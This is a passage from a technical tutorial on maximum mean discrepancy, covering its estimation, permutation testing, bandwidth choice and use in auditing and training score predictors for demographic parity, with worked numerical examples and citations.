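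| Pair of draws | Variance of the difference | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both from N(0, 1) | 2 | 1/√3 = 0.577 |
| Both from N(0, 4) | 8 | 1/√9 = 0.333 |
| One from each | 5 | 1/√6 = 0.408 |

So MMD² = 0.577 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.408 = 0.094. This kernel gives the same value for two normal distributions that each have a standard deviation of 1 and whose means are about 0.71 apart.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² is at most 2. All similarities lie between 0 and 1, so the average similarities within the two distributions add up to at most 2, and subtracting the similarity between the distributions can only lower that total. MMD is therefore at most √2, about 1.41. MMD² approaches 2 only when each distribution is concentrated near a single point and the two points are many bandwidths apart. The four scores above give 1.162 even though every score in one sample is below every score in the other.

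The upper limit of MMD depends on the kernel. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) sums five Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths, so a value's similarity to itself is 5 and MMD² can be as high as 10. With a linear kernel, MMD has no upper limit, because multiplying every score by 10 multiplies MMD² by 100. An MMD value is therefore hard to interpret unless the kernel and bandwidth are reported with it.

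### Sampling error and the permutation test

Gretton and colleagues prove a bound on the sampling error that holds for any two distributions. For a Gaussian kernel, the probability that the biased estimate of MMD is wrong by more than 2(1/√m + 1/√n) + ε is at most

2 exp(−ε²mn / (2(m + n)))

With 1,000 draws from each distribution, the estimate is within 0.25 of the true MMD at least 95 percent of the time. Gretton and colleagues call their bounds conservative, and the typical error can be much smaller. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), where the true MMD is 0.307, the estimate's standard deviation at this sample size is about 0.017.

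Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, describe how the error in MMD² depends on sample size. The error's standard deviation shrinks like 1/n when the distributions are the same, and usually more slowly, like 1/√n, when they differ. If the samples are unequal in size, the smaller one determines the rate, so collecting more data from a large group does little to reduce the error caused by a small one.

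An estimate above 0 might be due to chance. According to Wei and colleagues, researchers now usually check this with a permutation test:

1. Estimate MMD² for the two actual samples.
2. Pool the samples, divide the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes, and estimate MMD² again.
3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of all these estimates, including the actual one, that are at least as large as the actual one.

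If P and Q are the same, it makes no difference which sample a value came from, so the actual estimate is no more likely than the others to be among the largest. Researchers usually treat a p-value of 0.05 or less as evidence that P and Q differ.

The four scores in the example can be assigned to two samples of two in six ways. The biased estimates are 1.162, 0.567 and 0.220, and each occurs twice because swapping the two samples doesn't change the estimate. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, even though the actual samples give the largest estimate. With four scores in each sample there are 70 assignments, so the p-value can be as low as 2/70, or 0.029.

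A large p-value doesn't show that the distributions are the same, since the samples may be too small to reveal a difference. Yang, Liu and Evans (2026), in *Data Fusion with Distributional Equivalence Test-then-pool*, face this problem when deciding whether to add patients from an earlier clinical trial to the control group of a new one. They use an equivalence test, which assumes that the MMD is at least some margin θ and rejects that assumption only if the estimate is far enough below θ. The test therefore requires evidence that the distributions are similar, but researchers have to choose θ by deciding how large an MMD is negligible, which depends on the kernel.

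No test can reliably detect every difference at a fixed sample size. Gretton and colleagues show this by drawing m² values from P and defining Q as the distribution that gives each of those values equal probability. More than 60 percent of the time, a sample of m values from Q contains no repeats and is indistinguishable from a sample from P. A characteristic kernel guarantees that the true MMD is above 0 here, but not that a test can detect the difference with m observations.

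### Choosing the bandwidth

With a very small bandwidth, hardly any two values count as similar. With a very large one, all values do. MMD approaches 0 in both cases, even if the distributions are different and the kernel is characteristic. For N(0, 1) and N(0, 4), it changes as follows:

| Bandwidth | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 1 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.0006 |

As the bandwidth shrinks, the biased estimate instead approaches 1/m + 1/n, whatever the distributions are, because each value becomes similar only to itself. For two samples of two values each, it approaches 1.

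Papers also define the bandwidth differently. Schrab writes the Gaussian kernel as exp(−(x − y)²/λ²), without the factor of 2. Under that definition, a bandwidth of 0.2 gives an unbiased estimate of 0.533 for the four scores instead of 0.769.

The most common rule is the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth to the median distance between values in the pooled sample. The six distances between the four scores are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, so the median is 0.3. With this bandwidth, the unbiased estimate becomes 0.722 and the biased one 0.922. Gretton and colleagues used the rule as a compromise between bandwidths that are too small and too large, and left the best choice open. *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2025) still describes the rule as standard in experiments because it performs well, although most theoretical guarantees do not cover it. The rule is safe to use with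 a permutation test because the median distance stays the same however we divide the pooled sample.

The median can still be a poor choice of bandwidth. In one artificial example, *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) tested whether two distributions were further apart than a set tolerance, using samples of 150 from two-dimensional normal distributions. The test detected the difference in 33 percent of trials with the median bandwidth, 90 percent with 0.3 times the median, and 4 percent with twice the median.

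Recent methods choose the kernel using the data. Wei and colleagues split the data in two, use one part to find the kernel with the highest ratio of estimated MMD² to its standard deviation, and run the test on the other part. Choosing and testing on the same data would produce too many false positives, because the search would favour kernels that exaggerate chance differences between the samples. Wei and colleagues also allow samples of different sizes, whereas earlier versions of the method assumed equal sizes, which could mean discarding data from the larger sample. *DUAL* (2025), which learns several kernels at once, acknowledges that splitting leaves less data for the test but argues that better kernels can more than make up for it.

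Another approach, used by MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE, combines many bandwidths and uses the full samples. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compares its own test with these two methods and with the median heuristic. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives a theoretical reason not to rely on one fixed bandwidth. If the bandwidth does not depend on the sample size, the test's worst-case performance against some natural classes of difference is below the best possible.

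The simplest precaution when reporting a distance rather than running a test is to give results for several bandwidths. A single bandwidth chosen because it gives the largest or smallest value would make the distributions look more different or more alike than a typical bandwidth would.

### Computing cost

Both estimates compare every value with every other, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the total sample size. The 21,790 students in the law school data form about 237 million pairs. A full table of similarities would take about 3.8 gigabytes at 8 bytes per entry. A permutation test can reuse the table, because only the assignment of values to samples changes.

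Gretton and colleagues also give an estimate whose cost grows only in proportion to the sample size. It takes two new values from each sample at a time, calculates

k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

and averages the results. It is unbiased but less precise, since it ignores most pairs. For the four scores, it gives 0.595 if the second sample is in the order 0.6, 0.8, and 0.942 if the order is reversed. The average of the two is 0.769, the ordinary unbiased estimate.

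A block estimate divides the samples into blocks, calculates the unbiased estimate in each one and averages the results. Splitting two samples of 10,000 into 100 blocks reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 100. However, in *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) note that tests based on blocks are less likely to detect a difference, so they use the full estimate for their main tests.

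Random features avoid comparing pairs altogether. For a Gaussian kernel and one-dimensional values, we draw D random numbers w_i from a standard normal distribution and D random numbers b_i evenly from 0 to 2π, and define

φ_i(x) = √(2/D) cos(w_i x/σ + b_i)

The inner product of two such vectors approximates the kernel, so the squared distance between the samples' average vectors approximates the biased estimate of MMD². The computation time is proportional to D times the sample size. Botros and Tomczak (2018), in *Hierarchical VampPrior Variational Fair Auto-Encoder*, present this as a way to avoid the slow full calculation during training. With a fixed, finite set of features, the approximate kernel is no longer characteristic, because different distributions can have the same D averages.

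For one-dimensional data such as scores, an exact calculation can be fast. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) cites euMMD, an algorithm designed for this case. The Laplace kernel shows why a shortcut is possible. Sort the values from lowest to highest and let T_j be the total similarity of the jth value to all lower ones. Then

T_j = (T_{j−1} + 1) × exp(−(x_j − x_{j−1})/λ)

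Each total can be computed from the previous one, so a single pass through the sorted values gives the sum over all pairs. Doing this for each sample and for the pool gives all the sums needed to compute MMD². For the law school data, this replaces 237 million comparisons with a sort and about 22,000 short steps for the pool.

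## Measuring demographic parity with MMD

Let P be the distribution of scores in group 0 and Q the distribution in group 1. With a characteristic kernel, the MMD between P and Q is 0 exactly when distributional parity holds. A value above 0 is harder to interpret because it depends on choices the auditor makes beforehand.

### From predictions to a reported value

An auditor can check the law school's predictor in seven steps:

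1. **Collect predictions for new applicants.** Their records should play no part in training, since a model may treat the groups more alike on its training data than on anyone else.
2. **Choose the output to compare.** This can be the decision, the score or, for a predicted probability p, the logit log(p/(1 − p)). Logits stretch the scale near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.999 are 3.0 apart as logits, while 0.5 and 0.519 are only 0.08 apart. The sensible choice is the output that affects the applicants.
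3. **Split the predictions by group** and note the size of each group.
4. **Fix the kernel and bandwidth**, using the same ones for every predictor in a comparison. *Existence-Field Diffusion Model for Spatial Point Processes with Variable Cardinality* (2026), which compares generated sets of points with real ones, takes the median distance from the training data and keeps it for all methods.
5. **Estimate MMD²**, preferably without bias if the groups are small or differ in size.
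6. **Run a permutation test** by shuffling the group labels.
7. **Report the result** with the kernel, bandwidth, estimator, group sizes and p-value, and state whether the figure is MMD or its square.

To get a margin of error, which the permutation test does not give, the auditor can repeatedly resample each group with replacement, recompute the MMD estimate and report the range that contains the middle 95 percent of results. This bootstrap interval is unreliable when the true MMD is close to 0, because the estimate's error then no longer follows a bell curve. It also leaves out the variation from retraining the model, which can be large. In *Retiring ΔDP*, ten runs of one debiasing method on the Adult dataset gave an average gender disparity of 0.88, on a measure that runs from 0 to 2, with a standard deviation of 0.43.

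### Yes-or-no decisions

For decisions, MMD is just the ordinary parity gap in other units. Let p and q be the groups' selection rates, and take a kernel with k(0,0) = k(1,1) = 1, such as the Gaussian. A share p of group 0 has the feature vector φ(1) and the rest have φ(0), so the group's mean embedding is pφ(1) + (1 − p)φ(0). Group 1 has the same formula with q in place of p. Subtracting one from the other gives

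μ_P − μ_Q = (p − q)(φ(1) − φ(0))

The squared length of φ(1) − φ(0) is k(1,1) + k(0,0) − 2k(0,1), which equals 2(1 − k(0,1)). Therefore

MMD² = 2(1 − k(0,1))(p − q)²

If the school admits 40 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other, the gap is 10 percentage points whatever the bandwidth, but MMD² is 0.0079 with a bandwidth of 1 and 0.0173 with a bandwidth of 0.5. Squaring can also exaggerate progress, because halving the gap cuts MMD² by 75 percent.

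Other distances between distributions also reduce to the gap in selection rates, as *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves for the Wasserstein distance. Si, Murthy and colleagues note in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections* (2021) that testing a single criterion of this kind for two groups only requires comparing two averages, which a t-test or a permutation test can do. An auditor who has only decisions should report the selection rates instead of MMD.

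### How bandwidth and scale change the value

MMD is more useful with scores. Consider two predictors whose scores follow a bell curve in each group. The first has the unequal spreads used earlier, with an average of 50 in both groups and standard deviations of 5 and 10. The second has averages of 50 and 55 and a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. The table gives MMD² for a Gaussian kernel.

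| Bandwidth, in points | Unequal spreads | Averages 5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.061 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 0.0006 | 0.0089 |

The first predictor looks less fair at bandwidths of 5 and 10, and the second looks less fair at 20 and 50, so an auditor could reverse the ranking by changing the bandwidth.

The reversal happens because MMD with a very wide Gaussian kernel depends mainly on the difference in means. For one-dimensional data, *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport* (2026) proves that MMD² multiplied by the squared bandwidth approaches the squared difference in means as the bandwidth grows. For the second predictor at a bandwidth of 50, this approximation gives 25/2,500 = 0.01, close to the actual 0.0089.

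*Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) reports similar behaviour at an ordinary bandwidth. For fifteen pairs of datasets, MMD² at the median bandwidth was always between 0.64 and 0.67 times the value predicted from the difference in means, so it measured little beyond that difference. One-dimensional scores can behave differently. The first predictor has no difference in means, yet its MMD² is 0.061 at a bandwidth of 10, slightly above its median distance of 7.

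Changing the scale of the scores has the same effect as changing the bandwidth. If we divide all the first predictor's scores by 10 and keep the bandwidth at 5 points, MMD² falls from 0.094 to 0.0006. Every applicant keeps the same rank, and the school can make the same offers by dividing its threshold by 10. Setting the bandwidth to the median distance for each predictor would undo this change, but then predictors with different spreads would have different bandwidths.

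*Retiring ΔDP* proposes that a measure of parity should stay the same under any invertible transformation of the scores. That is reasonable if the school uses scores only to rank people. If an insurer uses them as prices, dividing them by 10 shrinks the disparity, so the measure should shrink too.

### Why values from different papers are not comparable

Two papers can report different values for the same data and predictor. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that multiplying a kernel by a constant c multiplies MMD² by c, so a larger value may reflect only the kernel's scale. It therefore compares kernels by how often their permutation tests detect a known difference. *Existence-Field Diffusion Model for Spatial Point Processes with Variable Cardinality* uses two versions of MMD with the same median distance m. One divides squared distances by 2m² and the other by 2m. If m is 10,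 the bandwidths are 10 and about 3.2, and the predictor with unequal spreads gets an MMD of 0.25 with the first and 0.29 with the second. A third paper might report the square of the first value, 0.061.

A shared kernel and bandwidth do not remove every problem. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* constructs pairs of distributions that all have an MMD² of 0.005 but different p-values in samples of 50. The p-values were lower when the values within each distribution were more similar to each other. The paper proposes dividing MMD² by a term that falls as this similarity rises. For a Gaussian kernel, the result is

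MMD² / (4 − E k(x, x′) − E k(y, y′))

This lies between 0 and 1, but it still depends on the bandwidth.

The most practical remedy is to translate MMD into a familiar disparity. For example, with a bandwidth of 10 and two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 10, a 1-point difference in averages gives an MMD of 0.044. An auditor could publish a short table of such reference values. They would be guides only to the size of a disparity, because raising one group's standard deviation from 10 to about 11 while the averages stay equal gives the same MMD.

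### Significant differences and large differences

A low p-value means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference may still be too small to matter. Suppose each group has 100,000 people, scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the group averages differ by a quarter of a point. An MMD test with a bandwidth of 10 will almost certainly find a significant difference, even though the selection rates differ by at most 1 percentage point at any threshold. According to Wei and colleagues, an MMD test will detect any difference in mean embeddings if the samples are large enough.

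Now suppose each group has 20 people and the averages differ by 5 points. The selection rates differ by up to 20 percentage points. Even a t-test, which is well suited to this kind of difference, would detect the difference in averages only about a third of the time. A negative unbiased estimate of MMD² would not establish parity, since it can result from chance.

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to checking the quality of medical data, suggests judging practical relevance by Cohen's d, the difference in averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. This measure works for the predictor with averages 5 points apart, which has a d of 0.5. But it misses the difference in spreads for the other predictor, which has a d of 0, so the auditor also needs the selection rates at several thresholds.

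Some audits pass a system if they find no significant difference between groups. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Error Parity Fairness*, apply this rule to the distributions of prediction errors. Small audits pass more easily under this rule because they have less power to detect a difference. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, instead develop equivalence tests, which require evidence that the MMD is below a margin θ. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* assumes that the distance is within the tolerance unless the data show otherwise. In a fairness audit, Liu and Gandy's approach requires the school to show that the disparity is small, while the other requires critics to show that it is large.

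The ordinary permutation test works for neither version because shuffling the labels simulates identical groups, while both tests allow the groups to differ. Liu and Gandy offer two methods, one based on a normal approximation and the other on the bootstrap. The first can produce too many false findings of equivalence when the samples or the margin are small. The second controls this error better but is less likely to detect equivalence when the distributions really are close. They also propose setting θ to the smallest value that gives the test a chosen chance of success. This is convenient, but it would allow a larger disparity in a small audit than in a large one. A school should choose θ from the disparity it is willing to accept, using reference values like the 0.044 above.

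### Several groups and small groups

With more than two groups, the auditor can calculate MMD for each pair and report the average or the largest value. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) defines both summaries for selection rates, while Jiang and colleagues add up the Wasserstein distances over all pairs. Suppose nine of ten groups have the same distribution and the tenth has an MMD of 0.3 from each of them. Only 9 of the 45 pairs differ, so the average is 0.06, while the largest value is 0.3. The average understates how far the tenth group is from the others, and that group may be the one the audit is meant to protect.

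The largest value has a different drawback, because one of 45 estimates is likely to be high by chance. To allow for this, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the group labels across all ten groups, find the largest of the 45 values each time, and compare the actual maximum with those from the shuffled data.

Neither summary shows which group gets the higher scores, because MMD has no sign. For this reason, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) keeps the sign of the difference in its measure of parity. An MMD report needs to include the group averages and a plot of the witness function, which shows the scores at which each group is more common.

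Combining attributes such as race, sex and age soon produces groups too small for reliable estimates. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that fixed thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. The four-fifths rule has both problems. Suppose a school admits each applicant with a probability of 30 percent, regardless of group, and exactly 30 percent of a large reference group get in. A group of 10 has a 38 percent chance of failing the rule. But two groups of 10,000 with admission rates of 30 and 26 percent pass, although the difference is more than six times its standard error.

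Ferrara uses a standard large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian inference for small ones, and calculates the smallest disparity an audit could detect at each group size. The same calculation would help with MMD. If the smallest detectable disparity in a group is a 30-point gap in selection rates, the auditor should report that limit instead of a pass.

### Continuous attributes

A sensitive attribute such as age has no natural groups, so the result can depend on where the auditor divides the ages. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) avoids this division. It is the squared MMD between the actual distribution of pairs (Ŷ, A) and the distribution obtained by matching predictions with attributes at random, which makes them independent. The similarity of two pairs is the similarity of their predictions, k, multiplied by the similarity of their attributes, l.

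For a sample, let k_ij be the similarity of the predictions for persons i and j, and l_ij the similarity of their ages. The biased estimate is

HSIC = mean(k_ij l_ij) + mean(k_ij) × mean(l_ij) − 2 mean(k̄_i l̄_i)

Here k̄_i and l̄_i are person i's average similarities to everyone in the sample, including themselves. With characteristic kernels, the true HSIC is 0 if and only if the predictions are independent of age. The auditor tests for independence by shuffling the ages and recomputing the estimate.

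HSIC can detect relationships that correlation misses. Suppose a third of drivers are 20, a third are 45 and a third are 70, and an insurer predicts high risk for the youngest and oldest and low risk for the rest. The correlation between age and predicted risk is 0, but HSIC is 0.035 if l is a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 25 years and k is 1 for equal predictions and 0 for different ones.

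*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, generalised demographic parity, which compares the average prediction at each age with the overall average. This also detects the insurer's pattern, but would miss a predictor whose scores become more spread out with age while their average stays the same. Lee and colleagues use distance covariance, a related measure of dependence, and put several attributes into one vector to cover their intersections. HSIC can also cover intersections if l compares the whole vector.

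For two groups with population shares π and 1 − π, HSIC is a multiple of squared MMD. If l is 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, then

HSIC = 2π²(1 − π)² × MMD²

*Information Constraints on Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2018) derives this relationship but drops the factor of 2 between two lines of the proof. The error is harmless there, but the dependence on π matters for an audit. At an MMD² of 0.094, HSIC is 0.012 if the groups are the same size and 0.0004 if one group is 5 percent of the population. HSIC can therefore be low even when a large disparity affects a small group. *FairSplit* (2026) proves an HSIC-based upper limit on the parity gap for any number of groups, and the limit is weakest for the two rarest groups. When the groups are known, pairwise MMD is the safer measure.

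### MMD and other measures of parity

The two predictors from the bandwidth table show how the choice of measure affects a comparison.

| Measure | Unequal spreads | Averages 5 points apart | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 | 5 | Points |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.161 | 0.197 | Difference in selection rates |
| Maximal local disparity, ε = 2 points | 0.149 | 0.194 | Difference in selection rates |
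| Wasserstein-1 | 4.0 | 5 | Points |
| Classifier test (best possible AUC) | 0.705 | 0.638 | Probability |
| MMD², bandwidth 10 | 0.061 | 0.047 | Depends on the kernel |

The predictor with unequal spreads ranks as less fair under the classifier test and MMD², but as fairer under the other measures. Neither ranking is wrong, because the measures weigh differences between distributions differently.

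**The mean gap**, the difference between two groups' average predictions, is easy to understand but can miss most of a disparity. In an example from *Retiring ΔDP*, a debiasing method applied to the Adult dataset cut the mean gap between men and women by 95 percent, from 0.259 to 0.013, but reduced the area between the density curves of their predictions by only 18 percent.

**The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance** is the largest gap in selection rates at any threshold, which makes it the most natural measure for a school that will apply a threshold it has not yet chosen. It ignores how far apart the scores are. If everyone in group 0 scores 50 and everyone in group 1 scores 50.1, the distance is 1, its maximum, while MMD² with a bandwidth of 10 is 0.0001. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is also weak at detecting differences in the tails. Gursoy and Kakadiaris prefer the Anderson-Darling test, which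 is more sensitive to those differences and can compare several groups at once. They then use permutation tests of the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis to find out what kind of difference it has detected, a follow-up that would also suit MMD.

**Maximal local disparity** modifies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance to discount gaps that span a very narrow range of scores. *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers* (Jin, Li and Feng, 2024) defines it by taking the smallest gap within ε of each threshold, then the largest of these values. With ε = 0, it equals the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. With ε = 0.1 points, the disparity between scores of 50 and 50.1 disappears. The auditor has to choose ε, just as an MMD user has to choose a bandwidth, but ε is easy to interpret because it is in score units.

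**The Wasserstein-1 distance** is in the same units as the score, which for an insurer may be dollars. Because it averages over thresholds, it can hide a large gap in a narrow range. Jin and colleagues compare two models on the Adult dataset. The first had a lower average gap than the second (0.066 vs. 0.072) but a higher maximum gap (0.240 vs. 0.136). A bank that set its threshold at the worst point would therefore have a much smaller gap with the second model.

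**A classifier two-sample test** trains a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's score. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) measures the second model's success by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Under parity, the AUC is 0.5 for any classifier. An AUC of 0.5 does not establish parity, because the classifier may be too simple to detect a difference. For the predictor with unequal spreads, a classifier that uses only whether the score is high gets an AUC of 0.5, while the best possible classifier uses the score's distance from 50 and gets 0.705. Like the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, AUC ignores how far apart the scores are.

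**The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence** uses the same kernel averages as MMD but compares the directions of the two mean embeddings and ignores their lengths. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, prefer it partly because MMD can be large when groups' predictions differ in variance or scale. At a bandwidth of 10, the divergence is 0.059 for the predictor with unequal spreads and 0.083 for the other, which reverses MMD's ranking. Lower sensitivity to variance is a doubtful advantage for measuring parity, since a difference in variance violates parity.

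The measures often agree in practice. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) compares three pairs of racial groups on United States income data. AUC, Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein-1 all put the pairs in the same order, with values of 0.709, 0.338 and 0.256 for the most unequal pair and 0.628, 0.216 and 0.143 for the least. (The table labels the middle figures as p-values, but they vary so little over 100 samples that they are probably distances.)

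For a single score and a few groups, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and Wasserstein distances are better main figures to report than MMD, because their units are easier to interpret for the people who have to act on them. MMD is more useful when each prediction has several parts, such as probabilities for several possible outcomes. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) calculates the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for one outcome at a time, which can miss differences in how the probabilities vary together. MMD with a characteristic kernel compares all the probabilities jointly.

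## Training predictors with an MMD penalty

The law school can also include MMD in training, so that the finished predictor is close to parity. It chooses the predictor's adjustable parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) + λ × MMD²(scores in group 0, scores in group 1)

Here L(θ) is the average prediction loss, such as squared error, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. With a very large λ, training may give everyone the same score, which has an MMD of 0 but is useless. Training needs group labels, but the finished predictor, unlike quantile mapping, doesn't need a new applicant's group as an input.

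A finite λ usually leaves some disparity. Suppose the best possible predictions average 80 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, the groups are the same size, and the predictor is flexible enough to shift each group's scores separately. With a linear kernel, MMD² is the squared gap between the averages. Moving each average s points towards the other adds s² to the mean squared error, so the school minimises

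s² + λ(20 − 2s)²

The best s leaves a gap of 20/(1 + 4λ) points, which is 4 points at λ = 1 and about half a point at λ = 10.

### One training step

Training repeats the following step many times:

1. Draw a batch of past students from each group.
2. Compute their scores and the average prediction loss.
3. Compute the three kernel averages (within group 0, within group 1 and between the groups) and combine them into MMD².
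4. Calculate the gradient of the loss plus λ × MMD² with respect to θ, and change θ slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

The earlier example illustrates the penalty's effect. Group 0 has scores of 0.2 and 0.4, group 1 has 0.6 and 0.8, and a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2 gives a biased MMD² estimate of 1.162. For simplicity, the gradient step here adjusts the scores directly and ignores the prediction loss. It moves each score by 0.01 times the slope of MMD², in the direction that reduces MMD².

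| Group | Score | Slope of MMD² | Score after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.192 |
| 0 | 0.4 | −3.71 | 0.437 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 3.71 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.76 | 0.808 |

MMD² falls to 0.879. The two middle scores move towards each other. The outer two move apart because spreading out a group lowers the average similarity within it. With a bandwidth of 0.5, all four scores would move towards the other group. In real training, the chain rule converts these slopes into changes to θ.

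### Scores, logits and representations

The penalty can apply to the final score, the logit, or an internal representation Z, which is the list of numbers that a neural network computes before its output.

Each probability corresponds to exactly one logit, so the groups' predicted probabilities have the same distribution exactly when their logits do. Penalizing one rather than the other can still change training, because a small change in the logit changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a penalty on probabilities has little influence on predictions near 0 or 1, whereas a penalty on logits can still move them.

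Parity of a representation Z is a stronger condition than parity of one score. If Z is independent of A, so is every function of Z, just as functions of the background variables U are independent of A. Every predictor that uses only Z therefore satisfies parity, including one that someone else trains later for another purpose. A predictor that also uses A or the original features may violate parity.

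It also requires exact independence. Suppose Z is a single number, equal to 0.50 for everyone in group 0 and 0.51 for everyone in group 1. With a bandwidth of 0.1, MMD² is only 0.01, but a predictor with a threshold of 0.505 selects all of group 1 and none of group 0. A small MMD limits the gap in average predictions only for smooth predictors. If a predictor is a weighted sum of the kernel's features and its weight vector has length B, the groups' average predictions differ by at most B × MMD, but a sharp threshold can't be written as such a sum.

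### From fair autoencoders to MinDiff

Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, applied an MMD penalty to a representation, Z. An encoder turns a person's record into Z, and a decoder reconstructs the record from Z. The decoder also receives the sensitive attribute, so reconstruction depends less on Z containing it, and the model assumes that Z and the attribute are independent. Information about the attribute can still leak into Z if the attribute is correlated with the outcome, and the MMD penalty is meant to remove it. With more than two groups, the method compares each group with everyone pooled together, which takes fewer comparisons than checking every pair. Botros and Tomczak note that the penalty matches the groups' distributions while letting individual representations differ.

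Google's version applies the penalty to predictions and matches error rates instead of overall parity. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, consider systems whose positive predictions harm people, such as filters that flag abusive comments. They compare groups only among negative examples, such as harmless comments:

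L(θ) + λ × MMD²(scores in group 0, scores in group 1, given Y = 0)

If this penalty is zero, the groups have the same false positive rate at every threshold, but their selection rates can still differ. Suppose a filter flags 10 percent of harmless comments and 90 percent of abusive ones in both groups. If 20 percent of one group's comments and 10 percent of the other's are abusive, the filter flags 26 percent of the first group's comments and 18 percent of the second's.

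An earlier Google method penalised the correlation between predictions and group membership among the negative examples. With two groups, zero correlation implies only equal average predictions, although Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) describes the method as essentially equalising both the average and the variance.

On the Adult dataset, Prost and colleagues trained a small network to predict high income and averaged 20 runs for each value of λ. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5 percent accurate and the false positive rates of men and women differed by 12 percentage points. The correlation penalty could not reduce the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell as low as 65 percent at high values of λ. The MMD penalty reduced the gap to less than 1 point while accuracy stayed above 83 percent. Gaussian and Laplace kernels gave similar results.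 Kernel lengths close to the standard deviation of the scores gave the best trade-offs, and much shorter lengths reduced accuracy.

Prost and colleagues also tested the method on two of Google's large systems. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and still 2.82 times with MMD. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty cut a gap in ranking accuracy by 60 percent, and MMD cut the remaining gap by 65 percent, to about 14 percent of the original. Google reported in 2020 that it had launched improvements in several content moderation classifiers. The guide from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, recommends the method for balancing either false positive or false negative rates.

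Chung, Chiu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space*, extend the idea to equalized odds. They split each batch by group and outcome, then apply the penalty to the logits separately for people with Y = 0 and people with Y = 1. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict the label "attractive" in CelebA, a collection of labeled celebrity photographs. The method reduced the equalized-odds gap between men and women from 23.7 to 2.5, while accuracy fell from 82.6 to 80.8 percent. This penalty is unsuitable for a school that wants demographic parity, because equalized odds generally conflicts with parity when base rates differ.

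### Small batches

Estimating MMD from small batches can make the penalty ineffective. Suppose a batch of 64 students contains 6 from a minority and 58 from the majority, and both groups' scores have the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation equal to the bandwidth. The true MMD² is 0, but the biased estimate averages 0.078. That is larger than the true MMD² when the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart, which is 0.047.

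The bias also affects what the network learns. It shrinks as the scores within each group become more alike, so the penalty pushes scores towards a single value even when parity already holds. This push is strongest in the smaller group. The formulas in the papers by Louizos, Prost and Chung all use the biased estimate. The unbiased estimate avoids this push but is still noisy in small samples.

Splitting a batch by outcome as well leaves even fewer students in each group. If a quarter of the minority students have Y = 1, a random batch of 64 contains fewer than two such students on average, and about one batch in five contains none. Drawing a fixed number of students from each combination of group and outcome helps. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) gives an error rate for a related method, which matches scores between groups by optimal transport. The error shrinks like 1/√m for batches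 with m samples from each group, so halving it takes batches four times as large.

### MMD-B-Fair

The raw MMD is also hard to balance against other goals. Deka and Sutherland tried minimising a normalised MMD between the groups' representations alongside a classification loss. The penalty outweighed the loss, so the representations were perfectly fair but predicted the outcome no better than chance.

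Their method, MMD-B-Fair, instead minimises the power of an MMD test, the probability that the test detects a difference between the groups. Power lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty is bounded. Training also maximises the power of a second test, which compares people with different outcomes, and minimises an ordinary classification loss.

For an ordinary test with m people per group, power is approximately

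Φ((MMD² − c/m)/√V)

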